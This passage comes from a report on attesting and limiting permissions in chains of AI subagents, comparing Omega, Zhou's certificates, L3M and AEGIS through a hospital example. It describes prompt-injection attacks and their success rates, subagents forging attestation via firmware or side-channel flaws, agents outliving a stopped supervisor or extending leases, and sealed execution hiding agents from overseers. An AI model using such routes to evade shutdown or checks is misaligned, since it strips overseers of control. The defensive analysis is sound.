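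If the image reader had permission to search the web, however, it could leak a patient's name and diagnosis in a search query without starting any helper. The launcher would have worked correctly but not prevented the leak, because the search tool was allowed.

### Omega and the gaps in long chains

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines attestation with separate limits for each agent. Omega runs many agents in one SEV-SNP virtual machine and their models on a protected NVIDIA graphics processor. A supervisor program launches the agents and sets which tools each may use and which other agents it may contact. A policy engine outside the agents checks every request to use a tool or contact another agent.

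Starting a separate confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds, which would be impractical for a subagent that works for half a minute. Omega started an agent about 181 times faster. Attestation took 8.3 seconds to check the platform, 15.6 to measure the model and 1.6 to measure the agent, but Omega can reuse most of these results instead of repeating every step for each task. Each task then adds about 0.2 seconds for its input and output.

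Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, such as hidden instructions to email a secret file or buy an item twice. Without policies, between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. With policies, none succeeded, though stopping one kind depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. The researchers wrote the policies for these attacks, so the test shows that Omega can enforce a suitable policy but doesn't show whether a developer would think to write one. Checking a request took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to produce it.

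The policies only partly restored the agents' usefulness, since blocking a harmful action doesn't return a misled model to its task. With the strongest of the three models, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary prompts. That fell to 71% when prompts contained malicious instructions, and rose to 81% when Omega enforced its policies on those prompts.

The prototype didn't include the hardware privilege levels that are meant to separate agents from the policy engine, and the tests ran without trusted boot. The threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service, and assumes that nobody compromises a component after Omega has validated it. The paper describes no rule that compares one agent's policy with another's. Ordinary agents can call each other but have no command for starting new ones, so whether a subagent inherits its parent's constraints depends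 on the developer who configures the supervisor.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys confidential computing for AI agents. It describes Omega as one of the more complete systems but finds that Omega doesn't fully solve the problems of freshness and provenance in long delegation chains.

Freshness means the evidence is recent. Suppose the image reader attested its helper at 9:00, the coordinator attested the image reader at 9:50, and the hospital attests the coordinator at 10:00. The hospital then has new evidence about the coordinator but hour-old evidence about the helper. Provenance means knowing which components influenced a result. If the coordinator returns a diagnosis, the hospital may want proof that it came from the approved image reader and not from text that another agent supplied.

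According to Forough and colleagues, no current TEE can by itself combine such evidence along a whole chain, and nobody has proposed a complete method for doing so. In Wagner's transitive attestation, each program checks the next, but those programs have fixed roles, whereas agents may choose their helpers while they work.

Forough and colleagues also point out that a user's intention usually passes down the chain in ordinary language, which each agent can misunderstand or change. A signed manifest solves this problem for constraints that software can express as a list, such as "no outside email", but not for instructions such as "look only for signs that matter to this patient's treatment".

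### Certificates, proofs and monitoring

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) addresses agents that acquire new tools after being approved. A certificate names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tool list. Whenever the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the agent's current tool list and refuses if the hashes differ. If an agent approved for writing and testing code adds a web browser, it loses access until someone issues a new certificate.

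The certificates form a tree with people at the root. A child's certificate can't allow a higher risk level, more models or a higher request rate than its parent's, and it must allow fewer levels of delegation. However, this rule doesn't compare tool lists, so a subagent could hold a tool its parent lacks if the tool's risk level is low enough. The hospital would need to add a check that the subagent's tools are a subset of its parent's. The rule also limits each child's request rate but not the combined rate of several children.

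Zhou tested the system on a coordinator and four specialist agents that made real calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven attacks, including an added tool, a replaced model and a delegation that exceeded the allowed depth. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, and it added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took a minute. It cannot block hidden instructions in real time, but its records help investigators trace them later.

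Two kinds of tool limit what attestation can show about inheritance. The hash of a closed-source tool covers only its public description, so the supplier can change what the tool does without changing the hash. If a tool runs code, the certificate records that the agent can run code but not which code. If the image reader has such a tool, its tool list is a poor guide to what it can do unless a sandbox confines the code.

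Zhou also proves that one agent whose computation nobody can verify breaks the chain of evidence for every result after it. The proof concerns where an answer came from, not which tools an agent may use, so a data store can still refuse an image reader that lacks permission, even if nobody can tell which model the coordinator used. TEEs can supply the missing evidence, but Zhou notes that most services selling access to language models don't offer them. The alternative is to run the model again and compare the answers, which works much better for some models than others. Across nine models, repeated answers matched at 99% of character positions for the most consistent model and 17% for the least.

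Eisenach and colleagues use mathematical proof instead. They wrote L3M in Lean, a language that can check proofs about programs written in it. They proved that a subagent's permissions at launch never exceed its parent's, that the agent at the top bounds all its descendants, and that no agent can grant permissions to itself. L3M lends budgets to subagents rather than creating new ones.

The proofs have stated limits. The bound for the whole tree doesn't cover a person later giving a subagent wider permissions. The budget proof covers one batch of loans, so later loans and repayments would need a further proof. A distant hospital also can't learn from a proof about the code which code the company is running. Attestation could show this by giving the hospital the launcher's hash, and the proof would give the hospital a reason to trust that launcher. The combination seems promising because a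 launcher, unlike a language model, is small enough to prove correct.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for AI agents on supercomputers. AEGIS attests what an agent does rather than which hardware it runs on. Each agent gets a signed profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes its task requires. A collector in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends signed evidence to a verifier every second. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, revokes its access to shared files, suspends its job, or ends the job and cancels its credentials.

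AEGIS took about half a second to detect each of four kinds of attack, and it detected them in all three trials of each. By then, the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That would be a small loss from a large dataset, but it is enough to reveal a patient's name and diagnosis. A gateway that checks each action before it happens is therefore better for medical data, though a monitor can also catch actions that bypass the gateway.

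AEGIS also compares agents with one another. If one writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier can raise an alarm, which helps enforce rules that two subagents could break together. It raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can't detect a violation the profile doesn't forbid, and that it relies on an uncompromised kernel, collector and job scheduler. An attested launcher could check some of that software, so the two approaches would work well together.

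| Design | How it limits subagents | Main gap for certifying inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | A measured policy engine checks every request | No rule that compares a child's policy with its parent's |
| Zhou's certificates | A child's risk level, models, rate and depth can't exceed its parent's | The rule doesn't compare tool lists |
| L3M | Proved code checks each launch | A distant party can't tell which code is running |
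| AEGIS | A monitor compares each agent's actions with its profile | It reacts after the violation and trusts the operating system |

### What the certificate could cover

With a sound launcher and hardware, a hospital could rely on some claims about a subagent but not others:

| Claim | Can attestation support it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent uses only the listed tools | Yes | Every call must pass through the measured gateway |
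| It sends data only to the listed destinations | Yes, apart from side channels | The gateway must control every connection |
| It and its own subagents stay within the parent's budget | Yes | The launcher needs a counter that cannot run backwards |
| Every agent with access to the data started through the launcher | Yes | Each tool and data store must refuse all others |
| It will use its tools harmlessly | No | The model's behavior |
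| It has the same intentions as its parent | No | Nobody can read these from a hash |
| No agent elsewhere is doing part of its work | No | Outside services would have to cooperate |

The last row is a problem whenever a subagent can reach the open internet. The subagent could describe a scan in words to another company's chatbot and ask for a diagnosis. That chatbot is in effect a new subagent, but no launcher has checked its permissions. To claim that every subagent inherits the policy, the hospital has to restrict web access, either by blocking such services or by requiring attestation from them too.

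A model can cause harm with allowed tools without being malicious. An image reader with permission to write reports may confuse two patients, and its report will still reach the hospital through the proper channel with a valid certificate. As with Jin and colleagues' guardrail, the proof shows that a check ran but doesn't establish that the outcome was safe.

### An operator and a subagent as attackers

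The certificate offers less protection against an attacker who owns the server. If the analytics company owns it, the company can alter the launcher to approve any manifest. On Intel's TDX, it could then use DDRop to put the approved launcher's measurement into the attestation report. The hospital would receive valid evidence that every subagent had inherited its parent's constraints, even though the launcher had never compared them. As with other software, the remedy is to run the agents in a data center that the company doesn't control.

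A subagent that can act only through software is in a much weaker position than an attacker with physical access, because it can't attach a device to the memory. Most published software attacks on confidential virtual machines start from the hypervisor or administrator rights on the host, while the subagent runs inside the guest and can only produce text and request tools. It would first have to find a flaw in the wrapper, the gateway or the guest's kernel. A subagent that can run its own code has more ways to look for one. It might also observe other agents on the same processor through a side channel, and the basic version of the Foreshadow attack needed no administrator rights.

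The distinction disappears if an agent controls the servers. MilanLaunchy and BadFuse require full control of a server's software and the ability to rewrite its firmware, but they don't require opening the case. An agent that maintains a company's AMD Milan servers might have those permissions. It could in principle extract the root seed and sign false reports for any subagent. Agents that a launcher restricts should therefore never administer the machines that run the launcher, or hold accounts that can rent new ones.

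For a subagent without such powers, the sandbox and the gateway provide most of the protection, and they would work just as well on an ordinary server. Attestation gives remote parties evidence that these defenses are in place.

### How failures add up along a chain

Each link in a chain of agents is another place where the protection can fail. Suppose each of five links has a 2% chance of failing, for example because of a flaw in its gateway, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails is:

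1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

The 2% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure, but the calculation shows why limiting the depth of delegation is useful. AESP's default maximum is five levels.

Failures often aren't independent, because all the agents may run on the same type of processor. Suppose the only risk is a 2% chance that someone finds a way to forge that processor's reports. The chance of any failure is then 2% rather than 9.6%, but a failure affects all five links at once. If the links were independent, the chance of all five failing together would be about 3 in a billion.

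Which case is worse depends on how the agents share the data. If every agent holds the full patient records, a single failure leaks them all, and using five different processors only gives an attacker more potential flaws to exploit. If each subagent receives only the data it needs, different hardware limits the damage. A flaw in one processor type might then expose ten scans instead of ten thousand, whereas a flaw shared by every processor would let the attacker target the coordinator directly.

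### Stopping an attested subagent

A TEE doesn't let an AI agent resist being switched off, because the host can still stop the virtual machine. Finding every subagent is harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor whose subagents keep running unnoticed after it is terminated. The paper recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

L3M records every agent's parent. When someone retires an agent, the system first retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest, and deletes their permissions so that nothing can run under their names again. A stop signal may not work if a machine is offline or its owner ignores the signal. Leases cover both cases because access ends unless someone renews the lease.

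The launcher should never let a subagent's lease end later than its parent's. Suppose each agent can renew its subagent's lease for ten minutes, and the hospital stops the coordinator at 12:00, just after it has renewed the image reader's lease. The image reader can work until 12:10. Without this rule, it could renew its helper's lease at 12:09 and the helper could continue until 12:19, with each further level adding almost another ten minutes. With it, everything below the coordinator would lose access by 12:10.

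An expired lease prevents a copy elsewhere from obtaining new data or using protected tools. It doesn't erase what the copy has already decrypted, and a model with its own computer can keep running. The measured wrapper could delete its data when the lease ends, but a host could pause the wrapper first.

Sealed execution also makes the agents harder to supervise. The encryption that keeps a cloud provider from reading patient data also keeps the analytics company's safety staff from seeing what the subagents are doing. The staff can switch off a virtual machine, but from outside they may see little reason to do so. Logging therefore has to be part of the measured code, so that a subagent can't run without it.

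Omega records launches, tool calls and policy decisions in a tamper-evident log and returns the relevant part with each result. L3M stores a record of each action before starting it. A stricter gateway could hold each action until a log server controlled by the overseers confirms the entry. A host that blocked the log would then also block the tools.

A complete log would contain patient data, so the policy has to specify who may read it. Zhou's system stores only hashes of the messages, and the parties produce the originals if there is an investigation. This protects privacy but gives overseers little to examine while the agents are running. Overseers could instead receive tool names and destinations in readable form, with only the message contents hashed.

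### Does a single company need attestation?

A company that runs every agent on its own machines can enforce inheritance without attestation. Its launcher can compare each subagent's permissions with its parent's, its gateways can block forbidden calls, and its engineers can inspect the launcher and gateways directly. L3M, for example, makes this comparison at launch without attestation. Attestation would add cost and complexity, and it wouldn't protect the company from its own management, which could change the reference values along with the software.

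Attestation becomes useful if the company doesn't trust everyone who can change the launcher. A separate team could run the key service and release keys only to an attested launcher. An administrator, or an agent with an administrator's password, might still be able to replace the launcher, but the replacement would have a different measurement and so receive no keys. The company must keep the key service out of the agents' reach, because an agent that could edit the list of approved measurements could add its own.

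Attestation is also useful when outsiders bear the risk. A hospital has no access to the analytics company's servers, and a regulator may not want to rely on the company's description of its agents. Similarly, when a coordinator at one company uses a subagent at another, neither company can inspect the other's launcher. But both companies would have to use the same format for permissions. If one manifest allows "messages" and the other allows "email", the launcher can't check whether one is a subset of the other until someone defines the terms.
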